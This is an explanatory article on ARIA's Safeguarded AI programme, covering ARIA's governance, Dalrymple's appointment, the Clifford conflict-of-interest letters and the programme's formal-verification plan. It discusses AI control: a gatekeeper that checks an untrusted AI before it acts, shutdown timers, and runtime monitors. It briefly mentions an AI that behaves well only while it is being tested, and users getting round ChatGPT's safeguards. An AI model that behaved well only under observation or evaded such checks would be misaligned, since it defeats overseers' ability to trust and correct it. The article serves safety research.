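# ARIA's 2023 appointment of David "davidad" Dalrymple and the Safeguarded AI programme

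## The appointment and the powers of an ARIA Programme Director

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a UK public body that funds high-risk research with unusual independence from ministers. On 11 September 2023 it named its first eight Programme Directors, scientists and engineers hired for fixed terms to design, fund and steer research programmes. One of them was David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher and software engineer who goes by "davidad". In December 2022 he had proposed the Open Agency Architecture, a scheme for using powerful AI only inside a system that checks the AI's plans against a formal model of the world. At ARIA he turned it into a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. ARIA hired Dalrymple before the programme had a budget, which needed separate approval later.

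Dalrymple works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers and users intend, even when a system is more capable than the people supervising it. Much of the field trains a model towards good behaviour and then tests samples of what it does. Dalrymple wanted to use formal verification, proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement in every case the mathematical model covers. For example, an engineer checking a railway junction can simulate ten thousand timetables and look for collisions, or can write the signalling rules as mathematics and prove that no permitted sequence of moves puts two trains on the same stretch of track. The proof covers timetables that nobody thought to simulate, but it does not cover broken rails if the engineer left them out of the rules.

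### How ARIA chose its first directors

ARIA opened its call for applicants in February 2023, a month after its legal creation, and held a finalist day in May, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2023-24* (2024). Nearly 400 people applied. The agency spent over 80 hours reviewing applications and 66 hours interviewing, according to its *Introducing our Programme Directors* (2023). If the first figure includes every reader's time, each application got about twelve minutes on average, so ARIA probably relied mostly on the interviews and the finalist day to choose. Scientists and innovators from ARIA's Board and its network of advisers joined the sixteen finalists at the British Library. ARIA appointed eight of the finalists, roughly one in fifty applicants.

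The UK had no similar post to copy, so before opening the call, ARIA interviewed 60 experts who had worked at or with the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and its sister agencies, and asked what makes a programme director succeed. ARIA's corporate plan, *The edge of the possible* (2024), lists the qualities the agency looked for alongside technical expertise: independence of thought, adaptability, willingness to fail and change course, and the ability to lead with conviction. ARIA did not require a particular degree or career. The eight directors included a plant biologist, an electrochemist, a professor of vision science and two Cambridge physicists who shared a post.

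Before joining ARIA, Dalrymple was a research fellow in technical AI safety at Oxford. He had also co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin, led an international neuroscience collaboration, and worked as a senior software engineer at Twitter and several startups. He dates his serious interest in AI safety to around 2017, when he settled on formal methods as a neglected approach.

ARIA gave no specific reason for choosing Dalrymple in either the announcement or the corporate plan. It published general criteria and a short biography, but did not explain how he met the criteria. The announcement also gave little indication that an alignment programme was coming. ARIA listed four examples of areas its new directors wanted to explore (efficient AI computing, interfaces with the nervous system, programmable plants and advanced optics), and AI safety was not among them.

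### From the Act to the Programme Director

A director's authority comes ultimately from the ARIA Act 2022, which received Royal Assent that February. Under the Act, ARIA may fund and carry out research, and it may take into account the large benefits that can come from tolerating a high risk of failure. Ministers can still attach conditions to ARIA's grants, give it directions where national security requires them, and appoint or dismiss the Chair and most of the other non-executive Board members. They cannot dissolve the agency in its first ten years.

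ARIA and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then ARIA's sponsor in government, set out the working rules in the *ARIA Framework Agreement* of February 2023. Under the agreement, ARIA has "maximum autonomy over its research and project choice", and ARIA, "not ministers", sets the portfolio of programmes. Brightwell's *Thinking allowed*, a magazine feature on the agency's first year, calls this "total autonomy", which is too strong because the agreement also sets conditions.

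Three of its financial terms matter for a programme like Dalrymple's.

- **One business case.** ARIA had to clear a single business case with the Treasury for its whole first settlement, about £800 million over five years. As long as a programme stays inside the annual budget and the limits in ARIA's delegation letter, the agency needs no further business case from DSIT or the Treasury.
- **Novel research.** Public bodies must normally ask before they spend money in ways that are "novel, contentious or repercussive", the last meaning likely to set an awkward precedent elsewhere in government. ARIA must ask too, but novel or contentious research does not count. A plan to put mathematical guarantees around advanced AI would otherwise have been an obvious candidate for referral.
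- **Pay.** In September 2022 the Chancellor agreed that 24 senior posts could exceed the Treasury's pay approval thresholds for ten years. Four are executive posts and up to twenty are for programme managers, scientific staff or unit heads.

The most senior official at DSIT designates ARIA's Chief Executive as the agency's Accounting Officer, who answers to Parliament for the propriety, regularity, value for money and feasibility of its spending. If the Board instructs the Chief Executive to act against those duties, the Chief Executive should refuse and tell the department. Ilan Gur, who had been a founding programme director at the US energy research agency ARPA-E, was Chief Executive when Dalrymple joined. Kathleen Fisher, who came from DARPA and specialises in cybersecurity and formal methods, took over in February 2026.

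Authority passes from the department to the Board, from the Board to the Chief Executive, and from there to the executive team and the Programme Directors. Any power a director has over public money is therefore delegated, and the Chief Executive still has to account for its use.

### Three years, perhaps five

Directors typically serve for three years, with a possible extension of two, according to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026). The arrangement comes from ARPA, the American defence research agency founded in 1958 and now called DARPA. Dominic Cummings, later Boris Johnson's chief adviser, had argued in a blog post that Britain needed its own version of the agency. Fisher, who worked under the same rule at DARPA, calls a fixed term "an invitation to be bold". The reasoning is that people with little time will cut weak projects sooner, and that researchers who would not leave a good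 career permanently will leave it for a few years. Regular departures also bring in new people and new fields.

Three years is a short time for research. Most of the first Programme Directors started in October 2023 and ARIA opened its first programme funding call in March 2024, so about five months of their 36-month terms had passed before any research team could apply for programme money. ARIA's response is that programmes should continue after their founding directors leave. By the end of April 2026, Dalrymple had handed Safeguarded AI to Nora Ammann, who had worked on it from the start.

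### The £50 million question

The £50 million figure comes from the application form, which began with a question about what applicants would do if they could direct "up to £50m" towards a step-change in human progress. Gur told Brightwell that the question helped to find people who would leave a settled career for the chance. People often misread the figure as the sum each of the eight directors has to spend, and the same article describes each director as "commanding in the region of £50m".

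On the day of the announcement, none of the directors controlled a budget of that size. ARIA described their ideas as "early areas of exploration, not yet formal programmes", and said it would publish each stage and take comments before a programme was ready for "ARIA budget approval". The accounts are consistent with this description. ARIA spent £8.6 million from its creation in January 2023 to the end of March 2024, almost half of it on staff. Eight awards of £50 million would have committed £400 million, half of the agency's first five-year allocation. The £59 million later allocated to Dalrymple's programme, Safeguarded AI, also exceeds the form's upper limit.

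### What a director decides, and what needs approval

A programme begins with a broad area that the director thinks is important and under-explored, which ARIA calls an opportunity space. Dalrymple's was "Mathematics for Safe AI". The director publishes a description of the space, collects comments, holds workshops, and then writes a programme thesis, a public document setting out what the programme will fund and why. The consultation can change a director's mind. Dalrymple said that Tom Henzinger, a leading academic in the verification of neural networks, surprised him by arguing that checking a system while it runs would be critical for larger systems. Dalrymple concluded that every process verification depended on would have to run quickly and while the system was operating.

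ARIA's leadership team then approves or rejects the programme, with advice from outside experts who apply set criteria. At this stage, the Board makes sure that a sound process exists and that staff follow it, but does not choose programmes.

Once a programme has its budget, the director runs open calls for projects. Outside reviewers read the proposals, but the procedure favours the director. ARIA (2024) asks reviewers for scores and recommendations but not a ranking, so the director weighs the scores against each other. For one of the Safeguarded AI calls, outside reviewers saw only the technical parts of a proposal, and ARIA's leadership had to approve each reviewer beforehand.

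A director can also make smaller grants, called opportunity seeds, outside the main programme. Under the process described in ARIA (2024), the director and the reviewers meet to agree a shortlist, and the director then talks to each shortlisted applicant, typically for half an hour by video. The director leads the team that writes up the result and recommends whom to fund, but the recommendation still needs approval. Under later rules in ARIA (2025), directors must justify their choices internally and stand aside where they have a real or apparent conflict of interest, in which case they cannot see the proposal and another director leads the evaluation.

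A Programme Director can recommend which projects to fund, but does not make the final decision and cannot approve a programme budget. The director controls the programme's subject, thesis and technical goals, and steers the teams day to day. ARIA calls this "creative control", and it gives the director more influence than the approval rules suggest. By the time the leadership sees a set of projects, the director has defined what counts as relevant, shaped the call for proposals, read the scores and met the applicants. The leadership can reject the projects at that point, but would struggle to replace them with a different plan.

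Programme Directors can also stop projects. Matt Clifford, then ARIA's Chair, wrote in ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) that directors need the freedom to do this and to redirect funding when the work disappoints. Part of Safeguarded AI's original plan was dropped in 2025.

### The case for this discretion and the case against

In defending the model, Gur told Brightwell that he wanted directors to worry about having shaped a programme too timidly for its success to matter, rather than about missing its objectives. Clifford made a similar point about the agency as a whole, saying that there is always a temptation to look for quick wins and that if ARIA stays true to its mission, "only a fraction of our programmes will succeed". On this view, if every cautious reviewer can remove something from a proposal, the agency will end up funding what everybody already agrees on. An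 unusual proposal such as Dalrymple's therefore needs one informed person who believes in it and has the standing to push it through.

There is some evidence that ARIA uses its freedom to hold money back as well as to spend it. In the year to March 2026 it spent £152.3 million against an authorised limit of £183.9 million, and it says that it does not try to use up its limit. That is unusual for a public body and counts in the model's favour, but it is little evidence of whether the directors chose well, which ARIA expects to take a decade to show. The DARPA precedent also supports the model less than it appears to. Gur said that people who want ARIA to be like DARPA are usually thinking of "the myths of Darpa".

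The main objection is that the public has limited access to ARIA's reasoning. ARIA is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act 2000. A member of the public can ask the sponsoring department for information it holds about ARIA, but under the agreement ARIA is not expected to supply the department with anything for that purpose. The Environmental Information Regulations still apply to ARIA, and in November 2025 it answered a request under them about its duty to protect biodiversity (ARIA, 2025). Those regulations would not cover a request about why ARIA preferred one AI safety team to another.

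ARIA must publish the recipients of its programme funding, except where national security is at stake, along with its spending by region and data on its operating costs. The Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office, audits the accounts and may examine value for money, with access to the documents of the organisations that ARIA funds. The Public Accounts Committee can call the Chief Executive to appear before it. Parliament also applies less formal pressure. *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that Fisher defended the agency's American partnerships after pressure from the Lords.

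These checks cover accounts and outcomes, but the objection is about funding choices. An outsider can learn who won an award, but it is much harder to find out who lost and why, and ARIA does not give feedback even to unsuccessful applicants. The formal review of the agency is due in 2032, four years after a director who started in October 2023 and served the full five years would have left. The department can hold a review sooner, but only if ARIA agrees.

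### The Clifford letter

The most public test of these arrangements came on 2 September 2026, when Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced that ARIA's Chair, Clifford, was joining it as managing director of international affairs. He would deal with governments outside North America, and he intended to remain Chair of ARIA.

Two days later Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2026), she called the double role "a clear conflict of interest", given how much of ARIA's research involves AI. She asked what safeguards protected the agency's independence, what assessment officials had made before agreeing to the arrangement, and what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching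 Anthropic. She also asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having the person stand aside from particular decisions (recusal).

Clifford resigned before the government replied. He wrote that he did not want the new job to become "a distraction from ARIA's incredible work". In *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, Stan (2026) compares this explanation with a Guardian report that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, and observes that the same facts support both explanations.

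Chris McDonald, the science minister, replied on 18 September. His new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade had taken over as ARIA's sponsor. McDonald (2026) said that officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and had agreed safeguards in August, including recusal from decisions that could benefit Anthropic. Clifford would stay until 6 November while the department began to look for a successor. Until then, ARIA would agree no partnerships with Anthropic and would report to the department every fortnight on how the safeguards were being used.

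A Chair with a conflict of interest could influence ARIA's research through its strategy and senior appointments, even without a say in individual awards. The Board agrees ARIA's strategy and its appetite for risk. The Chair also appoints the Board's executive members, other than the first Chief Executive, in consultation with the other non-executives, and the leadership team approves programmes. ARIA says that Board members and advisers take no part in decisions on research funding and do not see proposals. If staff keep to that, Clifford could not have steered an award towards a favoured team. However, McDonald's conditions required Clifford to stay out of "commercial and funding decisions" that might favour Anthropic, which suggests that a Chair could otherwise be involved in them. Dalrymple had left his post months before the Anthropic job was announced, and neither letter mentions Safeguarded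 AI.

ARIA has other ties to the industry besides Clifford's. Sir Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has been one of ARIA's outside advisers since its first year, and Max Jaderberg, the chief AI officer of Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs, joined the Board in April 2025. An agency that funds AI research will want people like these involved, so it will keep facing the problem in Onwurah's last question. McDonald said he had asked his officials to look at ways to strengthen the department's handling of conflicts of interest, but he did not say when recusal stops being enough.

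## From the Open Agency Architecture to the Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple published the core of his plan on 20 December 2022, almost nine months before ARIA named him. He posted it on the forum LessWrong as davidad and called it an early draft. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* proposed a way to build an AI system that could help end the "acute risk period" without creating catastrophic risks of its own. The phrase refers to the years in which somebody could build a dangerously powerful AI and nobody has a reliable way to stop it.

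The Open Agency Architecture (OAA) separates jobs that a single neural network might otherwise do together: learning about the world and what people want, making plans, and acting on them. People can then inspect what passes between these jobs. Dalrymple did not think this separation had to make a system less capable. His example was MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which plans its moves using a learned model of the game.

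### The proposal step by step

The work starts with a world model, an explicit mathematical description of the environment in which the AI will act. AI systems draft it from scientific data and human ideas, and people review each change, much as programmers review each other's code. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an April 2023 explanation by Kolly and Segerie that Dalrymple proofread, compares the model to a cross between Google Earth and a video game. The model would use different sciences to describe the world at different scales. If a robot is running a chemistry experiment in a room, the model has to include the chemistry, but otherwise it can usually ignore the molecules.

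Scientists will be unsure about parts of any such model, so Dalrymple wanted a set of models instead of one best guess. Where the evidence does not support a single probability, the model uses a range, and a proof has to hold for every value in it. He took much of this from infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel that combines ordinary probability with worst-case reasoning.

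Other AI systems then help people state, in the model's formal language, what they want and what must not happen. Some of these systems search for loopholes, which are courses of events that meet every written requirement but that people would still strongly disapprove of. Most of the requirements are prohibitions, because the plan aims to avoid catastrophe and leaves most human values unspecified.

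Next, developers train a policy (a rule for choosing actions) inside the world model. A model checker, a program that works through all the behaviour a model allows, tries to prove limits on how often the policy would break the requirements. Since governments and other stakeholders will want different things, the developers produce several policies and a bargaining procedure selects one. The stakeholders' representatives compare what would happen with and without that policy, and decide whether to go ahead.

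Once deployed, the chosen policy sets strategy and assigns short tasks to narrower systems. Kolly and Segerie suggest a time limit of perhaps a week for the top-level policy and a minute for each narrower system. Operators monitor the results, and if something malfunctions, they can delete the top-level policy and repeat the earlier steps.

### The four hypotheses

Dalrymple wrote that the plan would work if four hypotheses were true. Under the **Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis**, developers can build a world model that is accurate enough to end the acute risk period and that a group of people understands as well as they understand existing science. Dalrymple had come to think that good enough models were plausible, though he had once shared the common objection that a proof about a model proves nothing about the world. He told Kolly and Segerie that building one would be among humanity's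 largest scientific projects, though cheaper than the Large Hadron Collider.

The **Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis**, which concerns the prohibitions, is that people can identify a set of understandable features of events that can all be kept near zero, and that doing so would make an existential catastrophe very unlikely. Kolly and Segerie give Dalrymple's analogy that you can protect your hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels, without understanding music. Dalrymple hoped to define many of the features as violations of boundaries, such as the one between a person's body and its surroundings. A system built this way could protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, which develops inside the boundary.

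The **Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis** is that developers will be able to train policies whose performance a formally verified checker can bound with high confidence, and do so soon enough to matter. A very capable AI can give the checker hints about where to look. Bad hints slow the checker but cannot make it accept a false result. Kolly and Segerie report that the best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022. But model checking had worked only in simple environments for policies trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards).

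Dalrymple was most confident about the **Time-Bounded Optimization Thesis**, which states that developers can put time limits on training goals so that capable agents avoid locking in their effects on the world. One method is to make the reward negative after a deadline. This creates a shutdown timer, which is easier to build than a shutdown button that an agent has no reason to resist.

Dalrymple expected that if any hypothesis failed, people would find out before deployment, making the attempt "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This is convincing if the failure is that researchers cannot finish a proof, but less so if the world model contains an unnoticed mistake, because the proof could still succeed. Critics of the plan concentrated on this kind of problem. Dalrymple also presented the OAA as a stopgap. He thought humanity would eventually need AI with a much deeper grasp of human values,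 but doubted that researchers would develop it in time.

### Drexler's open agency model

LessWrong's topic page on the Open Agency Architecture (OAA) credits it to both Dalrymple and Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford, but the two proposed different things. Kolly and Segerie say that Dalrymple took the name and many high-level ideas from Drexler, whose own essay on the model appeared two months after Dalrymple's post.

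In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler suggests dividing a large task, such as building a factory, among AI models. Some would propose plans, others would criticise and compare them, and others would carry out limited pieces of work under a budget and a schedule. He argues against picturing advanced AI as one agent that forms its own goals, plans in private and then acts. He stresses that the open agency model "describes roles and relationships, not the systems that fill those roles", so a very capable AI could fill any of them.

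In Drexler's model, a company has a simple open agency if one language model drafts plans, a second criticises them and a manager chooses among them. Drexler expects this separation of roles to make imperfect alignment methods more effective and their failures less severe. His model does not require a formal world model or a proof. Dalrymple's proposal is much more demanding, since a plan must also pass a mathematical check before anyone acts on it.

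### The thesis and the gatekeeper

After joining ARIA, Dalrymple first set out the wider field in an opportunity space, *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023), published that November. He held a workshop in December, and version 1.0 of the programme thesis followed at the start of February 2024. Outsiders still did not know the programme's budget. simeon_c's *Davidad’s Provably Safe AI Architecture* (2024), a forum post that marked the publication, estimated it at between £10 million and £50 million over three years. The launch announcement, ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), gave the figure as £59 million over four years.

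In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) begins the case for the programme with the weaknesses of two standard safety methods. In an evaluation, testers put a finite list of questions to a model, sample its answers and estimate how often it does something unsafe. Any problem they find is definite evidence, but if they find none, they still know little about how the model responds to other prompts or what happens when users build it into larger programs. In red-teaming, skilled people try to provoke the worst behaviour they can. Their attempts are more inventive than a fixed list of questions, but they work slowly and cannot try everything.

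Dalrymple wanted a guarantee of this form:

For every starting condition C in the set I: P(unsafe course of events, given C) ≤ p%

The set I can be infinite but, as with the railway proof, the guarantee does not apply to anything outside it. The guarantee allows failures at a rate of up to p%, and it concerns what happens in the modelled environment, whereas an evaluation usually looks at a model's answers.

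To obtain the guarantee, Dalrymple proposed a gatekeeper, an AI-built safeguard that lets an AI agent act only within verified limits. It has three AI components, each adapted from a frontier model:

- models that help experts to write the world model and the safety specification, which is a formal statement of which outcomes count as harm and how probable they may be;
- models that search for a proof that the agent meets the specification;
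- a training process that turns a powerful model into a neural network that is easier to verify.

People audit every change to the world model and the specification. The AI systems that help write them stay at roughly human level, but the proof search and the agent may be far more capable than any person. This division makes sense because an error in the specification could mislead its reviewers, whereas a simple program can reject a bad proof no matter what produced it.

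Some verification can happen while the agent is running. Before each action, a verifier checks that a backup controller could return the system to safety after it. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over, and the previous check has shown that it can return the system to safety. Engineers therefore do not need to prove in advance that every action the agent might choose is safe.

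### What counts as harm

The thesis contains an example of a safety specification. In words, it is:

P(the AI's actions harm someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing) < 1 in 10,000

To evaluate it, a computer runs the world model twice with the same weather, equipment faults and other unknowns, once with the AI controller acting and once with it doing nothing. If a storm cuts off a hospital's electricity in both runs, the resulting injuries do not count against the AI. They count if the hospital loses power only in the run where the AI acts. The computer has to consider the whole range of unknowns, and the total probability of cases that count must stay below the limit.

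Under this definition, a case in which the AI injures one person counts the same as one in which it injures a thousand, and people it saves do not offset people it harms. "Doing nothing" has to be defined carefully. If nobody else is balancing the grid, a controller that does nothing could cause a blackout, and then many injuries caused by a bad controller would not count because they would have happened anyway. Dalrymple offered the formula only as an example, and a real application would need its own comparison. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 thesis, still gives a comparison with doing nothing as an example of a specification.

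### How a proof certificate works

A proof certificate is data that lets a simple, trusted program check a proof found by an untrusted system. Dalrymple listed several kinds that the programme might use, including the supermartingale, a quantity whose expected value never rises. The following illustration uses the same mathematics as the supermartingale but is not from the thesis.

Suppose that a power reserve has no upper limit and starts with 20 units. At each step it gains one unit with probability 0.6 or loses one with probability 0.4. An operator wants to know the chance that it will ever run out. An AI proposes the certificate V(k) = (2/3)^k, where k is the number of units left. After one step from k, the expected value of V is:

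0.6 × (2/3)^(k+1) + 0.4 × (2/3)^(k−1) = (0.4 + 0.6) × (2/3)^k = (2/3)^k

The expected value therefore stays the same at every step. If the process stops when the reserve reaches zero, the average of V over all possible histories still equals its starting value, (2/3)^20, after any number of steps. V is 1 in every history where the reserve has run out, because V(0) = 1, and it is never negative. The proportion of histories where the reserve has run out therefore cannot exceed (2/3)^20, or about 0.03%. Since this is true after any number of steps, the same limit applies to the chance that the reserve ever runs out.

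A checker needs to confirm only that V is never negative, that V(0) is 1, and that the expected value of V does not rise. The last check takes one calculation, 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 3/2 = 1, which covers every k. The checker does not need to know how the AI found V or whether the AI is trustworthy. If the AI had instead proposed (1/2)^k, which would make the risk look like one in a million, the same calculation would give 1.1. The expected value would rise, so the checker would reject the certificate.

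Testing would be much less informative here. There is about a three in four chance that the reserve would not run out in any of a thousand simulated runs, and each run has to stop at some point. However, the certificate depends on the assumed 0.6 chance of a gain. If the true chance is 0.5, the reserve is certain to run out eventually.

Dalrymple's ranges of probability help here. If engineers know only that the chance of a gain is at least 0.55, the certificate (9/11)^k works for every value in that range, even if the chance changes from step to step. Allowing for this uncertainty raises the limit on the risk roughly sixtyfold, to about 1.8%.

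A neural network controlling a real grid is far harder to certify, because the checker cannot verify every state with a single calculation. Dalrymple envisaged dividing the possible states into a finite number of cases, each with its own certificate, and using logic to combine the results.

### The three technical areas

Dalrymple divided the programme into three technical areas and designed each to refute a reason for thinking that the approach would fail.

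| Area | Claim to refute | Planned demonstration | Treatment of results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TA1, Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world | Tools with which experts who are not mathematicians can write models and specifications, plus a proof checker | Open by default |
| TA2, Machine Learning | An AI that provably meets such a specification would not be economically competitive | A verified controller that, in simulation, performs better than uncertified ones and copes better with adverse events | Secure, with most inventions kept as trade secrets |
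| TA3, Applications | Even if such systems existed, the economy would adopt mainstream AI instead | An organisation using one in its actual operations | Ordinary commercial property |

TA1 needed a common language because real problems cross scientific fields. A lockdown changes both an epidemic and the demand for electricity, so a model of one may have to connect to a model of the other. Dalrymple wanted a general framework in which experts and AI systems could build many kinds of model, including differential equations and models of random processes. He did not want mathematicians to write a fixed list of everything in the world.

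Dalrymple planned to publish TA1's work as open-source code and open-access papers, so that others would adopt it and rival developers or governments could one day check certificates from each other's AI systems. For TA2 he planned a single institution in the UK with strong cybersecurity and strict confidentiality agreements. A reliable method for making AI follow any specification would also work for a malicious one, and he warned that success in TA2 would "substantially facilitate AI misuse". A diverse board would govern what the institution released, and its sole mission would be to make sure that benefits to humanity substantially exceeded risks.

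Developers could in principle keep their training methods secret and still let others openly check a system, because a checker does not need to know how they trained it. The checker would normally need access to the system itself, though. Dalrymple suggested zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, but noted that they require a lot of extra computation.

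For TA3, Dalrymple looked for problems that scientists already understand but that have many interacting parts, such as balancing an electricity grid or running a mobile phone network. He also wanted problems that come in different sizes, have existing methods to compare against, and are worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. These criteria made a successful demonstration more likely, but they also meant that success would be weak evidence that anyone could model less well understood parts of the world.

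### What Dalrymple kept and what he changed

The thesis kept the main steps of the 2022 proposal. AI helps people write a world model that they can audit, stakeholders negotiate the specification, and a trusted checker stands between an untrusted AI and deployment. The model still has to handle both ordinary probabilities and uncertainty that nobody can quantify.

The programme is much smaller in scale than the OAA, which called for a world model sufficient to end the acute risk period and a top-level policy that might build "planetary-scale infrastructure". A gatekeeper needs a model of only the parts of the world relevant to its task, and the programme aimed for a convincing demonstration in at least one narrow field. Dalrymple dropped the single top-level policy from the work he planned to fund. He kept defence against rogue AI as an eventual application, to follow if the programme persuaded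 governments and companies that the approach was practical.

He revised the thesis twice in 2024. In version 1.1 he moved the first funding for applications from last place to second, so that future users could explain their needs before other teams built the tools. ARIA filed the second revision, from August, as V1.2, although its cover still reads v1.1. This revision replaced TA2's four separate parts with four objectives for one large award. It also moved the work on how stakeholders agree on acceptable risks from TA2 to TA1, where several academic groups would do it in the open.

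The August revision also relaxed the guarantee by allowing some estimates that are only asymptotically correct, if the method also searched for worst cases. Such an estimate approaches the true probability as the computer does more work, but there may be no proof of how close it is when the computer stops, so it does not give the firm upper limit that the reserve certificate does. Dalrymple acknowledged that AI might not be able to find full proofs for the systems he had in mind, but he kept them as an option. The revision also brought back the time limits of 2022 by requiring safety guarantees to cover a specific field and a finite period.

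In March 2024 Dalrymple added a note to his original post calling it largely outdated. He had stopped using "OAA" as a proper name, but he still considered Safeguarded AI to be an open agency architecture. It fits Drexler's sense of the term, since different systems still write the model, search for proofs, check them and act.

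## The premises of the plan and how alignment researchers answered them

Alignment researchers wrote very little in public about the appointment itself. The earliest reaction on the field's main forums seems to be simeon_c's post *Davidad’s Provably Safe AI Architecture*, which appeared nearly five months after ARIA named Dalrymple and discussed the thesis rather than the appointment. simeon_c considered the plan the most credible alternative to scaling up today's language models, because researchers had failed to explain how those models work internally or to stop users from breaking their safeguards.

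Kolly and Segerie's explanation of the plan later drew comments on how Dalrymple had done the job. In a follow-up review there, one of the two wrote that Dalrymple had done "much better than expected" at ARIA, especially in building coalitions. The reviewer mainly complained that after two years nobody had published even a toy version of the system, and that the plan would probably not be ready in time. ARIA later invited applicants to build small prototypes, in settings such as Atari games. Another reader thought Dalrymple's team might be the best-funded AI safety group outside Anthropic, "but I never hear about them".

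### Supporters and critics

The plan itself drew far more comment. Its most prominent support came in May 2024 from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), which grouped it with several similar research agendas. The paper's 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. The paper defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee, which a verifier produces by checking the system against a safety specification and a world model. The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where feasible, it should also allow for more possibilities than can really occur, so that any error is on the safe side.

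Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot give this kind of assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day. An AI might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI to bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. The comparison is a good argument for theory but a weaker one for formal proof, which bridge engineers mostly did without.

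Bengio, who received the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, became the programme's Scientific Director later in 2024. According to ARIA's *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director*, he would advise on the whole programme, particularly machine learning (TA2) and applications (TA3). Bengio's own research agenda, Cautious Scientist AI, also aims for strong guarantees that an AI will not take harmful actions. Tegmark went further in his talk *Provably Safe AI* and proposed that governments ban artificial general intelligence (AGI) that has no quantitative safety bounds, as they ban untested drugs.

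Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argued that strong guarantees against the main AI threats were out of reach in the near term. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who likes formal methods and maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, made a similar case in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He had attended the workshop where the Guaranteed Safe AI paper was drafted and had been offered co-authorship, but did not believe the paper's core claims.

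Nora Ammann answered both of them in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She was not neutral, because she had gone to work under Dalrymple at ARIA. She explained in *New Executive Team & Board* that he had encouraged her to apply and that she had left the research organisation she co-founded to take the job.

### Can anyone model enough of the world?

Take again the power reserve that starts with 20 units. If the chance of a gain at each step is 0.6, the certificate proves that the reserve will run out with a probability of at most (2/3)^20, or 0.03%. Now suppose that the engineers measured badly and the true chance is 0.55. The probability of running out is then:

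(0.45/0.55)^20 = (9/11)^20 ≈ 1.8%

This is sixty times the certified limit. The proof contains no mistake and the checker would still accept it, because the checker never compares the figure of 0.6 with the real reserve.

Dickson gives an example of the same gap. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in the Perseverance lander's software would not make it fail on Mars. By one analysis, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk on Mars missions, and the proof did not cover the rest. Biology is much harder. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell far simpler than a human one. Dickson argues that to predict precisely what a new virus would do to a person, they would have to simulate some 36 trillion cells for years, after first measuring the body's starting state. Hatfield-Dodds says that a world model doesn't remove the problem ("you've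 just moved it around a bit"), since developers still have to show that the model matches reality.

Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without giving the exact temperature, and that limit may be enough for the proof. Similarly, she would check a virus by testing whether any pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells could let the virus in, rather than by simulating a whole body. This cautious test would also rule out some useful gene therapies.

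Engineers could treat the reserve the same way, by assuming only that the chance of a gain is at least 0.55 and accepting the higher limit of 1.8%. But they would need evidence that 0.55 is a safe minimum, which a proof can't provide. Ammann therefore adds a monitor, which compares incoming data with the model and switches to a backup system if they disagree. This would probably work for the reserve, because an operator would have time to notice the problem. If the true chance is 0.55, the runs that end in failure last 200 steps on average, and a failed run of that length has gains in only 45% of its steps instead of the expected 60%. Monitoring is much less useful if the first sign of a bad model is the disaster itself, such as the release of a pathogen.

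In a comment under Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds called monitoring an excellent idea but said it would be pointless if developers had a guarantee. This goes too far, because the guarantee depends on the model being accurate, which the monitor checks. He argues more convincingly that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they claim the method is feasible, but about advanced AI in general when they claim it is important.

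Ammann does not think the approach suits chatbots, systems that depend on what particular individuals do, or chaotic systems. She recommends it for electricity grids, supply chains and similar problems, and hopes that many narrow applications will together make society harder to attack. A reviewer of Kolly and Segerie's explanation doubted that even a robot factory could be made provably safe this way, and thought that doing so was close to the minimum the plan must achieve to be useful. The programme has not yet settled which systems the approach can handle. The first research item in ARIA's 2026 *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis V2* is "What systems and behaviours are we able to model formally?"

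### Can anyone write down what counts as harm?

When Dalrymple first posted his plan, a reader asked why he wanted a formal specification instead of having the AI refer directly to people's informal judgement. The reader argued that people do not carry a formal specification in their heads, are bad at judging formal statements even a few hundred lines long, and would have to use informal judgement to decide whether to trust the specification. Dalrymple answered that informal judgement is full of errors and inconsistencies, even when one person considers two equivalent situations. He said that in law, increasingly formal definitions of unacceptable behaviour have helped to reduce it without describing everything people value.

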